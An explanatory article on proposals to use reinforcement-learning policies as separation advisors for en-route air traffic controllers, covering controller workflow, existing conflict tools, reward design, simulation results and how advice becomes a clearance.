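# Learned separation advisors in air traffic control: the recommender role, human supervision and the studies needed before use

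## Air traffic separation and the proposal for a learned advisor

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a set distance apart by giving instructions to pilots. A learned separation advisor is a computer system, trained on data or in simulation, that proposes these instructions and leaves the decision to the controller. Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden (2023) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory suggested this role in *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks*, as a near-term use for a system they had trained by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions in a simulator and adjusts itself towards the ones that score well. Their suggestion is one short paragraph, and it depends on what controllers do, what help they already have and what it means for a person to supervise a machine.

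### The en-route controller's task

En-route controllers handle aircraft in the cruise and in the upper parts of the climb and descent. Air traffic services divide this airspace into sectors, which are blocks with fixed boundaries and usually a floor and a ceiling, and give each sector to one controller or a small team. The radar display shows every aircraft as a moving symbol with a label showing its call sign, level and speed. The controller predicts where the aircraft will be over the next several minutes and looks for conflicts. A conflict is a predicted loss of separation, meaning that two aircraft will come too close if nobody acts. To resolve one, the controller radios a clearance, which is an instruction or permission to fly, for example, a new heading, level or speed. The pilot reads the clearance back and follows it.

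The separation minimum is the closest that two aircraft are allowed to fly. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control. For en-route radar control, the FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* sets the horizontal minimum at 5 nautical miles below about 60,000 feet and 10 miles from that altitude up. In designated areas with good radar coverage, the minimum is 3 miles up to about 23,000 feet. The FAA's *Section 5. Altitude Assignment and Verification* requires vertical separation of 1,000 feet up to about 41,000 feet and generally 2,000 feet above that. Two aircraft need only one of these distances between them, so an airliner may pass directly over another that is 1,000 feet below. A loss of separation occurs when both distances are below the minimum at the same time.

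Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so they cover the five-nautical-mile separation minimum in under 20 seconds. Controllers therefore have to act well before the aircraft are near each other, using predictions that carry errors from wind, uncertain climb rates and pilots who respond sooner or later than expected.

Each flight must also leave the sector as coordinated with the next controller. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe this coordination as an agreement on a transfer point and a level. Many of them work at NATS, the main British air traffic service, and they base their account of the job on its first course for new controllers. Over five months, trainees complete about 30 simulated exercises in a fictional sector. They use a radar display and record their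 instructions on paper strips, while a colleague plays the pilots. Instructors grade them on safety, controlling technique, planning, coordination, communication and personal qualities such as resilience after a mistake.

Trainees in that course learn not only to keep the separation minimum but also to make sure, after every instruction, that the traffic would stay safe if they gave no more. Suppose one aircraft needs to climb through the level of another whose path it will cross. Trainees are taught to stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, or to turn the other aircraft to pass behind before clearing the climb, rather than let the first aircraft climb and watch the gap. An instructor can therefore judge a manoeuvre poor even if it meets the separation minimum, which matters for any system trained only to keep aircraft apart.

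### The tools controllers already have

Computers already do much of the predicting. The simplest tool, the short-term conflict alert, projects radar tracks a minute or two ahead and warns the controller if two aircraft would come too close. A medium-term conflict probe looks further ahead and uses more information. According to AINonline's *URET comes online en route centers* (2006), the first American probe, the User Request Evaluation Tool, had reached all 20 of the FAA's en-route centres.

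The FAA now builds this function into its main en-route computer system. According to the FAA's *Chapter 13. Decision Support Tools*, the software combines flight plans, forecast winds, aircraft performance and radar tracks to predict each flight's trajectory. It then compares the trajectories with one another and with closed or restricted airspace. The FAA glossary, reprinted in Angle of Attack's *Aircraft Conflict*, defines the alert colours: red for a predicted gap of 5 nautical miles or less, yellow for a gap between 5 and roughly 12, and blue for a conflict with a block of airspace.

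The controller decides how to resolve an alert. Under the FAA order, the controller must evaluate it and act as early as practical. When time allows, the controller considers a more direct route, a change of level or the removal of a restriction, along with the effect of each on the surrounding traffic. The controller can test a possible change through trial planning, in which the software checks whether the new trajectory would produce alerts of its own. The order allows controllers to use the display of predicted trajectories for planning and awareness, but never in place of the radar position.

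European tools go slightly further. The eATM Portal's *ER ATC 157*, an entry in the plan for modernising European air traffic management, describes a display that marks levels as free or occupied and lets the controller test a "what-if" trajectory. Marking the free levels narrows the options, but the controller still chooses among them.

Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no system in operation automated the controller's decisions, and that the tools in use predicted conflicts without suggesting what to do. This is a fair description of conflict resolution, but it is less exact for arriving traffic, where some tools compute part of an answer. For example, *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (Brittain, Yang and Wei, 2020) describes a scheduler, designed at NASA, that assigns aircraft conflict-free time slots at the point where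 their routes merge.

Computers were also working out resolutions before the 2023 proposal. The same 2020 paper describes NASA's Autoresolver, which generates candidate trajectories one at a time until one meets every condition. It did well in large simulations. The closest thing to an operational system that Carvell and colleagues could name was ARGOS, a prototype from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol that relies on hand-written rules of thumb. They blame the slow progress largely on researchers, who simplify the task to suit their algorithms until it no longer resembles the job. NATS has an interest in that diagnosis because it is building a more realistic test environment, but the 2023 proposal does start from a simplified task.

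### What Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden proposed

Brittain and colleagues built their system for air taxis. They simulated small passenger aircraft flying between 29 landing sites in New York City on existing helicopter routes. The aircraft flew in lanes stacked from 400 to 1,600 feet, at no more than 65 knots. They generated the traffic by assuming the service would take 5% of the city's taxi trade. No controller took part. Every aircraft carried the same policy, a trained neural network that used the observed traffic to select a change of speed, a change of level or no change every four seconds. The policy could not turn the aircraft, although controllers routinely assign new headings.

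The simulation counted a near mid-air collision when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The usual en-route separation minimum is about sixty times greater horizontally and ten times greater vertically. When at least 95% of the aircraft carried the policy, near mid-air collisions were about one-twentieth as likely as among aircraft that only followed their planned routes. The experiment did not compare the policy with a human controller.

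The authors nevertheless call the results promising for today's commercial aviation as well as for air taxis. Before full deployment, they say, the simulator would need to be more realistic, and they mention weather and action latency, the delay between choosing a manoeuvre and the aircraft carrying it out. A standards community would then have to form and validate the algorithm's safety and effectiveness, following the example of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system approved by the FAA and by RTCA, an American body that writes aviation standards. ACAS X uses dynamic programming, an older method of calculating the best action for each situation, and the authors accept that its approval process would need changes for a neural network. They also ask for a thorough understanding of how the learned system behaves, and for techniques such as adaptive stress testing, an automated search for situations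 in which a system fails.

The authors write that near-term deployment in commercial aviation "could be achieved through human supervisory control". The algorithm would act as a recommender, showing the controller a manoeuvre, called a resolution advisory, to resolve a potential conflict or improve efficiency. Before deployment, the authors want further simulation studies and human-in-the-loop experiments, in which real controllers work with the system in a simulator, "to understand the impact of real-world implementation". They don't specify which controllers or traffic to use, what to measure or what result would be good enough.

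The proposal also offers little argument for having a controller supervise the advisor. The reasoning is probably that nobody has yet settled how to approve a neural network that acts alone, whereas a controller who decides on every manoeuvre can stop a bad recommendation before it reaches the aircraft. This is sensible, but it makes the safety case depend partly on the controller recognising bad recommendations, perhaps in heavy traffic or after a long run of good ones.

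The supervised role also gives up part of the research's original aim. In the 2020 paper, Brittain and colleagues wanted aircraft to separate themselves in en-route sectors without a central controller, because human attention limits how many flights a sector can take. A recommender brings the controller back. If the controller has to examine every proposal as carefully as they would have worked out their own solution, that limit may hardly rise. Examining proposals less carefully might let the sector take more traffic, but it would weaken the check that justified the supervised role. Finding out which of these happens, and how often, requires studying controllers as well as simulating the algorithm.

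### What kind of supervision this is

The standard account of "human supervisory control" comes from the engineer Thomas Sheridan and a workshop he chaired for the US National Research Council. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives a strict definition and a broader one. In the strict sense, a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer itself closes the control loop by sensing the process, acting on it and responding to the result. An autopilot holding a selected altitude fits this definition. In the broader sense, the computer may only turn complicated data into a usable display, or a general command into detailed actions. Under either definition, the computer's main job may be to interpret information and advise.

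A separation advisor is supervisory control only in the broader sense, because its proposals have no effect on an aircraft until the controller accepts them and instructs the pilot, who then carries them out. Sheridan and Hennessy divide a supervisor's work into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary and learning from the experience. A controller with an advisor would do little of this instructing or intervening, because the advisor carries out no actions that the controller could interrupt. The controller would mostly judge proposals one at a time. Sheridan and Hennessy also warn that supervisory control relies on human decision-making and "is vulnerable to error in that decision making", which applies fully to a controller whose main task is making such decisions.

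Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separate four functions that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A conflict probe, an advisor and an autonomous controller differ mainly in how far they automate the last two.

| Function | Conflict probe with trial planning | Learned separation advisor | Autonomous controller |
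|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Computer gathers tracks, flight plans and winds | Computer gathers the traffic data | Computer gathers the traffic data |
| Analysing it | Computer predicts conflicts | Computer assesses the traffic | Computer assesses the traffic |
| Choosing an action | Controller devises a solution; computer can check it | Computer proposes a manoeuvre; controller accepts, changes or rejects it | Computer chooses |
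| Carrying it out | Controller radios the clearance | Controller radios the clearance | Computer sends the instruction, or the aircraft flies it directly |

The scheme rates automation of the choice of action on a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto. From level 7 upwards it acts by itself and tells the person less and less, until at level 10 it ignores the person. The 2023 recommender is at level 4. It would move to level 5 if the controller could accept a proposal with one click and the system then transmitted the clearance. The controller would then no longer have to put the instruction into words, and might lose a chance to notice a mistake.

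Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A controller using a probe learns something about the traffic by searching for a solution, whereas a controller using an advisor is given a finished solution and has to decide whether to trust it.

European planners distinguish between two jobs for the controller. In the *Automation roadmap* from SESAR JU, the European partnership for air traffic research, a "director" at automation level 2 evaluates the solution the computer ranks highest, improves it where necessary and has the final say. A "supervisor" at level 3 hands whole tasks or aircraft over to the automation and can override it. What Brittain and colleagues call supervisory control is therefore the director's job in European terms. The roadmap has Europe still at level 0 in 2030 and reaching level 2 by 2035.

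A planned date does not show that the advice is safe to follow, or that controllers will notice when it is not. Brittain and colleagues name two kinds of study that should come first but do not specify what they should involve. What would those studies, and any others, have to show before a controller uses such an advisor on live traffic?

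## How a learned system chooses a separation manoeuvre

In the 2023 Lincoln Laboratory system, a neural network takes in numbers describing the traffic and outputs a probability for each of six actions. Brittain and colleagues chose the network's inputs, the available actions and the penalty for each outcome, and training produced the rule that turns the inputs into probabilities.

### The decision problem

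Reinforcement learning requires the task to be expressed as a Markov decision process. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) defines this as a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of reaching each next state after an action, a reward for every step and a discount factor, γ, which gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything from the past that matters for the future.

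In the Lincoln system, the state is the traffic as one aircraft observes it, an action is a change of speed or level (or no change), and a simulator works out what happens next. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards:

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Brittain and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99. At four seconds a step, a penalty 69 steps (about four and a half minutes) ahead counts half as much as an immediate one. Training therefore favours acting well before two aircraft are close.

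A central program trains the shared network on the experience of every aircraft, but in flight each aircraft runs its own copy on its own observations. No program checks the chosen manoeuvres against one another. When they are compatible, it is because the policy learned in traffic where every aircraft used it.

### Turning a changing number of neighbours into a fixed-length vector

Each aircraft observes its own heading, altitude, speeds and accelerations, the time of day, its previous action and the positions of its next five waypoints. For every other aircraft within reach, it receives a similar set of numbers, along with that aircraft's relative heading, altitude, bearing and distance. These include the neighbours' waypoints, so the policy does not have to infer their intended routes from their tracks.

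An ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of inputs, whereas the number of neighbours changes as aircraft take off and land. Brittain and colleagues handle this with an attention network, which calculates a weighted average of the neighbours. Write *s* for the aircraft's own numbers and *h*ᵢ for those of neighbour *i*. The network first gives each neighbour a score:

$$e_i = s^{\top} W_1 h_i$$

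It then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$\eta_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp(e_j)}$$

The weights give an average of the neighbours, and a last step compresses each element of the result to between −1 and 1:

$$c = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \eta_i h_i, \qquad k = \tanh(W_2 c)$$

*W*₁ and *W*₂ are tables of numbers that training adjusts. Suppose two neighbours have scores of 2 and 0. Their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the first dominates the average. If a third arrives with a score of 0, the weights become 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, but *k* stays the same length. The network joins *k* to *s* and passes both through its remaining layers. Averaging loses some information, because two neighbours with identical numbers produce the same *k* as one.

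The form of attention affects safety. In *Comparing attention-based methods with long short-term memory for state encoding*, Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025) trained several versions of a system to keep 20 aircraft 5 nautical miles apart in randomly shaped sectors. One version scored neighbours by multiplying two sets of numbers, much as the Lincoln system does. Its best average over 100 episodes was 1.10 losses of separation per episode. Additive attention, which weights the two sets and then adds them, reached 0.61. Aircraft that flew straight to their destinations had about 20.

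Groot and colleagues also tried a recurrent network, which reads the neighbouring aircraft one at a time. It reached 0.65 when it read the nearest aircraft last, but did worse, at 2.47, when the order was random. Each figure comes from one training run, though repeated runs also favoured additive over multiplicative attention.

### Six actions and how training ranks them

The six actions are to slow down, keep the current speed, speed up, descend, keep the current level and climb. The policy chooses one at a time, so an aircraft cannot begin to slow down and climb in the same step. A climb or descent stops at the next lane, 300 feet away, and the policy has to choose that action again for the aircraft to go further.

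The training method, soft actor-critic, uses two kinds of network. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the total future reward that would follow each action. Forty simulations run in parallel and store the state, action, reward and next state at each step. A learning program draws batches of 512 of these records from a memory of eight million. It adjusts the critic's estimates to better match the records, then shifts the actor towards actions with high estimated rewards.

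"Soft" refers to a bonus for keeping options open. The method maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\big(r_t + \alpha H_t\big)\right]$$

where *H* is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the actions. *H* is zero if the policy always picks the same action and about 1.79 if all six are equally likely. The weight α sets the size of the bonus, which discourages the policy from settling early on the first tolerable habit. Brittain and colleagues found it essential to lower the target for *H* as training went on.

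Soft actor-critic can learn from records that older versions of the policy produced, so the simulations don't have to pause for each update. The system learned from 2.36 billion records in 10,000 training rounds. The group's earlier algorithm, from the 2020 paper, needs new records from the current policy for each update and learned from 256 million.

### What the reward pays for

The reward at each step has three parts: one for distance, one for the action and a constant charge of 0.001 that discourages aircraft from dawdling. With the published coefficients, the distance part is

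$$R_{\text{distance}} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{within 500 ft sideways and 100 ft vertically} \\ -0.1 + 0.0001\,d & \text{from 500 ft out to 3,280 ft} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *d* is the distance to the nearest aircraft. Keeping the current speed or level costs nothing, a change of speed costs 0.001 and a change of level costs 0.01.

Brittain and colleagues give the limits in feet but no unit for *d* in the formula. Metres fit, because 3,280 feet is about 1,000 metres, the distance at which −0.1 + 0.0001*d* is zero. If *d* were in feet, the term would turn positive beyond 1,000 feet and reward aircraft for staying near one another.

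If the nearest aircraft is 600 metres away, the rewards for that step are as follows.

| Choice | Distance | Action | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed or level | −0.040 | 0 | −0.001 | −0.041 |
| Change speed | −0.040 | −0.001 | −0.001 | −0.042 |
| Climb or descend | −0.040 | −0.010 | −0.001 | −0.051 |

The penalty for one altitude change is therefore the same as for being 100 metres closer to the other aircraft for one step, and the penalty for one speed change is the same as for being 10 metres closer. A near mid-air collision carries the same penalty as 100 altitude changes. Brittain and colleagues found these values by hand, adjusting one setting at a time, so the relative penalties have no backing from controllers or regulators.

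Climbing to the next lane barely changes the distance part. At 600 metres, another 300 feet of height adds only about 7 metres to the straight-line distance. The climb helps mainly by making the penalty of 1 less likely later, and the critic has to learn this benefit from experience.

The formula also takes no account of where the aircraft are heading. Two aircraft 2 kilometres apart on a collision course incur no distance penalty until they are within 1 kilometre. Controllers, by contrast, learn to leave traffic safe even if they give no further instruction. Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, wrote a reward closer to that rule for a British project involving NATS:

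$$r = \left(\frac{d}{150} - 1\right)\exp\left(-\left(\frac{m}{5}\right)^2\right)$$

Here *d* is the present distance in nautical miles and *m* is the smallest distance predicted if nobody intervenes. The policy incurs the penalty for a bad plan long before the aircraft meet. When two aircraft are still 75 miles apart, the penalty is 0.5 if they are due to collide, 0.18 if they will pass 5 miles apart and about 0.01 if they will pass 10 miles apart.

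Even a sensible reward mixes safety with other aims. In the experiments by Groot and colleagues, the additive version had its fewest losses of separation about halfway through training. It then earned more reward by flying straighter, even though it lost separation more often.

### Results over New York

Brittain and colleagues tested the trained policy on 100 three-hour windows of the simulated air-taxi traffic. They varied the fleet from 100 to 500 aircraft, though parking space at the landing sites limited the number operating at once to about 200. They compared the policy with aircraft that only followed their planned routes and with the 2020 algorithm, which they extended so that it could change level as well as speed.

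Their measure of safety is the risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 1 means no benefit. The new policy had a lower ratio than the 2020 algorithm at every fleet size. It did better even when the authors added errors to its position data and gave the older algorithm perfect data. The altitude errors had a standard deviation of 100 feet, as large as the vertical limit for a near mid-air collision.

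Both algorithms did worse when some aircraft received no information about their neighbours, and the 2020 algorithm declined more than the new policy. However, the 2020 algorithm became the safer of the two when 75% of aircraft or fewer carried a separation system. The new policy was clearly safer only above that share, and its ratio of 0.05 applies when at least 95% of aircraft are equipped.

This matters for an advisor because an aircraft whose controller rejects the advice behaves much like an unequipped one. The experiment does not test rejected advice directly, but it does suggest that the policy's best result depends on nearly all aircraft following it. The ratio also compares the policy with traffic that nobody is separating, which does not happen in a controlled sector.

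The policy left speed and level unchanged in 91% of its choices. It chose to speed up in 5%, descend in 2.8%, climb in 0.7% and slow down in 0.5%. The paper states that the policy preferred climbing, but its own table shows four times as many descents. It also presents the 91% as success in keeping manoeuvres to a minimum, which is fair for an aircraft that flies itself. But the policy makes a choice every four seconds, so the other 9% amounts to a manoeuvre about every 44 seconds for each aircraft. With 15 aircraft in a sector, a controller would receive one about every three seconds. Some would repeat or continue an earlier manoeuvre, but the raw output would still be far too frequent to read over a radio.

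### What systems of 2025 and 2026 achieve

*Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (Aziz and Wei, 2026) improves on the 2023 network by replacing its attention network with a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. The transformer processes each neighbouring aircraft as a language model processes a word. Earlier policies often failed when the layout of the airspace changed, so Aziz and Wei trained theirs on many generated layouts with different crossing angles and traffic densities. Near mid-air collisions fell almost to zero in airspace with and without fixed routes, and one transformer layer worked better than two or three. The system changes only speed, in steps of 5 knots, and its aircraft can avoid a conflict by slowing to a hover, which an airliner cannot do.

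Much of the other recent work concerns small drones and air taxis. *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025) reuses the 2020 attention design to manage both noise and separation for air taxis. The policy in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026) keeps drone collisions near zero with up to 35% corruption of the position data. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) extends the approach to mixed fleets and keeps the penalty of 1 for a near collision. In July 2026, *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) still used fixed routes, three speed actions and a separation distance of 100 metres.

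*Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting closer to airliner traffic. Its system guides one aircraft across a 400-kilometre square and must keep it at least 10 kilometres from others at the same level. It can combine a turn, a speed change and a level change, which gives 27 possible actions. The policy is a diffusion model, which starts from random scores for the 27 actions and refines them in ten rounds, guided by estimates of each action's value. This is meant to keep several good manoeuvres available in case the first choice is blocked.

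In 1,000 test flights through deliberately dense traffic, with 48 other aircraft that did not give way, the system reached its destination without a near collision 94.1% of the time. It lost separation in 2.8% of flights and had a near mid-air collision in 1.2%. A policy trained with proximal policy optimisation, the method behind the 2020 algorithm, reached its destination almost as often, at 93.3%, but lost separation in 10.7% of flights and had near collisions in 6.4%. This policy was less safe even though it had earned slightly more reward at the end of training.

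Carvell and colleagues reduced the large number of small instructions. Their policy steered two airliners through an artificial sector for half an hour, using turns of 10 degrees. When it only had to keep them on their routes, it gave an average of 113 instructions. A penalty for acting again within a minute cut this to 14.5. They then combined runs of identical turns before issuing them, so that seven right turns of 10 degrees became one of 70, and the average fell to 7.2.

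Those figures are for a policy that did not have to keep the aircraft apart. Once it also had to maintain 5 nautical miles of separation, it gave two aircraft 81 instructions in half an hour, or one every 22 seconds. It lost separation in one of 100 episodes, compared with nine for a policy trained directly on the larger turns. The method is a workable way to produce instructions that sound like a controller's, but the policy does not yet give them as sparingly as a controller does.

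### The distance from a controller's sector

The New York simulation and an en-route sector differ in most of the ways that make a controller's job hard.

| | New York simulation | En-route sector |
|---|---|---|
| Too close | 500 feet sideways and 100 feet vertically | Usually 5 nautical miles sideways and 1,000 feet vertically |
| Instructions | Speed and level | Headings, routes, speeds and levels |
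| Who responds | All equipped aircraft at once | The aircraft the controller calls, one call at a time |
| Delay | None between choice and action | Controller's decision, radio call, readback and pilot's response |
| Leaving the area | No agreement with another sector | Agreed point and level for the next controller |
| Weather | No realistic model | Wind errors, and storms that close off routes |

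An en-route version would need more than a new separation minimum in the program. The distance part of the 2023 reward covers 1,000 metres, which an airliner at 480 knots crosses in about four seconds, the time between two of the policy's choices. The reward would need a longer range and new coefficients, and the policy would then have to be retrained. Groot and colleagues did train with a 5-nautical-mile minimum, but their simulated aircraft change heading and speed instantly.

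Delay in carrying out a recommendation uses up much of the separation margin. If the controller and pilot together need 15 seconds to act on it, two airliners flying head-on will be 4 nautical miles closer. In the simulation, every aircraft can adjust at the same moment and again four seconds later, but a controller can speak to only one pilot at a time. A solution that needs five aircraft to move together may therefore be out of date before the last pilot receives an instruction.

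The choice of actions is also wider. Carvell and colleagues estimate that a real controller has well over 100 possible instructions for each aircraft, perhaps close to 200, including 72 headings at 5-degree intervals. They criticise much of the published research for leaving out vertical control or ignoring the number of instructions. They call a 2022 system by Vouros and colleagues an exception because it handles turns, speeds and levels as well as broader goals for the sector. But its reward penalises only actual losses of separation, so the policy can learn plans that a controller would judge extremely unsafe. Some researchers instead train systems on controllers' own solutions.

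In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) doubt that reinforcement learning is the right starting point, because its policies are opaque and rest on idealised conditions. Their alternative, Agent Mallard, picks manoeuvres from a list based on controllers' expertise. It simulates each plan up to an hour ahead, including wind changes, slow pilot responses and 15 minutes without radio contact, and searches for another plan if any aircraft come too close. So far it has resolved conflicts only in simplified scenarios, and it depends on aircraft following fixed parallel lanes. Because the simulation does not depend on how a manoeuvre was chosen, it could also check a learned policy's proposals before a controller sees them.

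## Turning the system's output into advice a controller can use

A useful resolution advisory has to be a single clearance that a pilot can fly for several minutes, and arrive early enough for the controller to check it. The learned policies described so far choose a small change every few seconds and don't allow time for checking. Much of what researchers know about closing this gap comes from advisors that work out manoeuvres by fixed rules or search. The display, the check and the radio call are much the same whichever method produced the manoeuvre.

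### One advisory, from prediction to turn

AWARE, a European research project, is building an assistant for en-route controllers. *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) describes the part of the assistant that finds and resolves conflicts. This part follows fixed rules, although others use machine learning. The paper's worked example is based on Swiss traffic from 4 July 2025, with aircraft entry times shifted to create conflicts.

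At 07:16:20 the tool predicts that in two minutes, two airliners will pass 1.5 nautical miles apart at almost the same level. One is cruising at 37,000 feet and the other is descending towards that level from 39,000. The tool finds such pairs by comparing the predicted paths of every two aircraft up to 15 minutes ahead. It calculates where they come closest, treating 1,000 feet vertically as equal to 5 nautical miles horizontally.

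The tool then tests nine manoeuvres by running each changed path through the same prediction. The cruising aircraft cannot climb because of a third airliner, and none of the five manoeuvres for the descending aircraft is free of conflicts. The two remaining options both send the cruising aircraft straight to a later waypoint on its route. The tool ranks options by safety first, then by flight efficiency, the size of any level change, the distance from the conflict and the change to the route. Here it ranks the nearer waypoint higher because that changes the route less.

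In exercises at the Malmö control centre in November 2025, the chosen manoeuvre appeared in a pop-up window beside the aircraft's label. The controller left-clicked to accept it or right-clicked to cancel it. The tool also records why other options failed, how long the advisory stays valid, whether the aircraft will need a second clearance to rejoin its route, and whether a neighbouring sector has to agree. In the Swiss example, agreement is needed because the waypoint lies in the next sector.

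Before accepting the advice, the controller has to confirm that the conflict is real and that the new path suits the rest of the traffic. The controller then gives the clearance by voice, and the pilot reads it back, which gives both a chance to catch a misheard number. The pilot enters the change, and the aircraft begins to turn. The controller also has to enter the new route in the computer, or later predictions will use the old one. With a datalink, the controller and pilot exchange text messages instead of speaking. This makes it easier to send a complicated route, but the controller still has to wait for the pilot to read the message and act.

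To allow for these steps, the AWARE tool tests each manoeuvre as if the aircraft began it immediately, after 15 seconds and after 30 seconds. It labels the manoeuvre conflict-free only if all three paths are clear, and it recalculates after 30 seconds. In the Swiss example, the controller would have to make the check, obtain the next sector's agreement and call the pilot within those 30 seconds, so the proposal may come too late to use even though it meets the tool's rules.

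### From small actions to one clearance

In a learned advisor, a policy would replace the nine candidate manoeuvres. The 2023 policy chooses an action every four seconds, and Carvell and colleagues' policy chooses one every six seconds, the interval between radar updates in Britain. A controller would say "turn left 30 degrees" once, whereas such a policy might choose a 10-degree turn three times in a row. Carvell and colleagues developed action-stacking, which merges such a run into one instruction by using a penalty during training and a short procedure during use.

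The penalty discourages the policy from acting again too soon. If *n* is the number of six-second steps since the last instruction, the penalty at each step is

$$r_a = \begin{cases} \dfrac{n}{10} - 1 & \text{if } n < 10 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If *n* starts at zero when an instruction is given, the penalties for a single instruction are 1, 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1, which add up to 5.5. Seven instructions a minute apart bring a total penalty of 38.5, but seven on consecutive steps bring only 11.5, because each new instruction restarts the count before the rest of the previous penalty builds up. The policy therefore learns to make a large turn as a quick series of small ones, followed by a long pause.

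During use, a program queries the policy for an action, updates the aircraft's target heading, and queries the policy again without moving the simulated traffic forward. It repeats this for as long as the policy gives the same turn for the same aircraft, then issues the total as one instruction. The procedure works only with the penalty. Without it, the policy kept switching between left and right turns to hold the aircraft on the centre of its route, and a program cannot merge opposite turns into a useful instruction. The same method turned 15 small climb instructions into one clearance to the final level.

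Carvell and colleagues illustrate the method with two aircraft flying towards each other. Stacking cuts the number of instructions from 15 to 7, which include a left turn of 40 degrees and a right turn of 70 degrees, and the aircraft stay 18 nautical miles apart. This example is far from typical, since the same policy averaged 81 instructions. A policy trained directly on the larger turns averaged 126.

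Stacking also leaves out the aircraft's return to its route. A heading stays in force until the controller changes it, so an aircraft that turns away from its route needs a second instruction to return. Hah, Willems and colleagues (2013), in *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain*, distinguish between open clearances, which leave the return undecided, and closed ones, which include it. One menu in their study lists a closed clearance with a 40-degree right turn now and, in seven minutes, a direct return to a named point on the route.

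A developer could find the second half by running the policy forward in a simulator until it turns the aircraft back, and then show both parts together. The advisor would also have to keep its proposal steady. If it reran the policy at every radar update, a slight shift in the traffic could change a 40-degree proposal to a 50-degree one while the controller was still reading it. A fixed period of validity, as in AWARE, avoids this, but the advisor must still withdraw a proposal that becomes unsafe.

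### How checking uses up the gentler options

The two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so with *t* minutes left they are 16*t* miles apart. If one turns by an angle θ, its path relative to the other swings by half that angle, and the closest distance between them becomes

$$d = 16\,t\,\sin\!\left(\frac{\theta}{2}\right)$$

A miss distance of 5 miles therefore requires a turn of about 10 degrees at 3.6 minutes and 18 degrees at 2 minutes. Controllers usually want more than the separation minimum. Nine controllers interviewed by Pérez-Castán and colleagues considered an extra 2 to 5 miles appropriate in en-route sectors, to cover prediction errors and slow responses.

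| Time left when the aircraft turns | Turn needed to miss by 5 miles | Turn needed to miss by 10 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 4.5° | 9° |
| 6 minutes | 6° | 12° |
| 4 minutes | 9° | 18° |
| 3 minutes | 12° | 24° |
| 2 minutes | 18° | 36° |
| 1 minute | 36° | 77° |

The calculation assumes that the aircraft changes direction instantly, which makes the later rows too optimistic. Aircraft on crossing or overtaking paths usually close more slowly than in this head-on case, which leaves more time.

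Hah and colleagues timed one controller handling an advisory. The controller clicked on a red conflict warning, which opened a menu with the highest-ranked manoeuvre highlighted. The proposed level was free of traffic but broke the usual rule that eastbound flights use odd thousands of feet and westbound flights even ones. The controller opened the list of other levels at 13.5 seconds, chose 40,000 feet at 20.9 seconds and sent the clearance by datalink at 32.1 seconds.

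Suppose an advisor proposes a 10-degree turn when the two head-on aircraft are four minutes from meeting. If the aircraft turned at once, they would miss by 5.6 miles. After a 32-second delay, not counting the pilot's response time, the same turn would leave 4.8 miles, which is a loss of separation. The controller has only 25 seconds before the 10-degree turn stops being enough. A 20-degree turn proposed at the same moment would remain sufficient for more than two minutes, but the detour would be longer.

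An advisor that always proposes the smallest safe turn therefore gives the controller the least time to check it. To leave time for checking, the advisor has to propose a larger turn or give its advice earlier. Earlier advice is less reliable, because errors in the predicted wind, speed or climb rate have longer to grow. Eight minutes before a predicted conflict, a turn of less than 5 degrees may be enough, but some of these conflicts would not have happened even without a turn.

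### Ways of offering advice

Designers can offer a manoeuvre in several ways, and these ask different things of the controller.

| Form of advice | What the controller has to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the controller's own plan | Notice the problem, think of a solution and enter it | The controller does most of the work |
| One proposal on request | Decide when to ask, then judge the answer | The controller may not ask, or may ask too late |
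| One proposal always shown | Judge or dismiss each proposal as it appears | Proposals interrupt, even for conflicts the controller has already dealt with |
| Several ranked options | Compare the options, then judge the best one | Reading takes time and attention from the radar picture |
| Execution after a period of notice | See the notice and finish checking before time runs out | A missed notice may have the same effect as approval |

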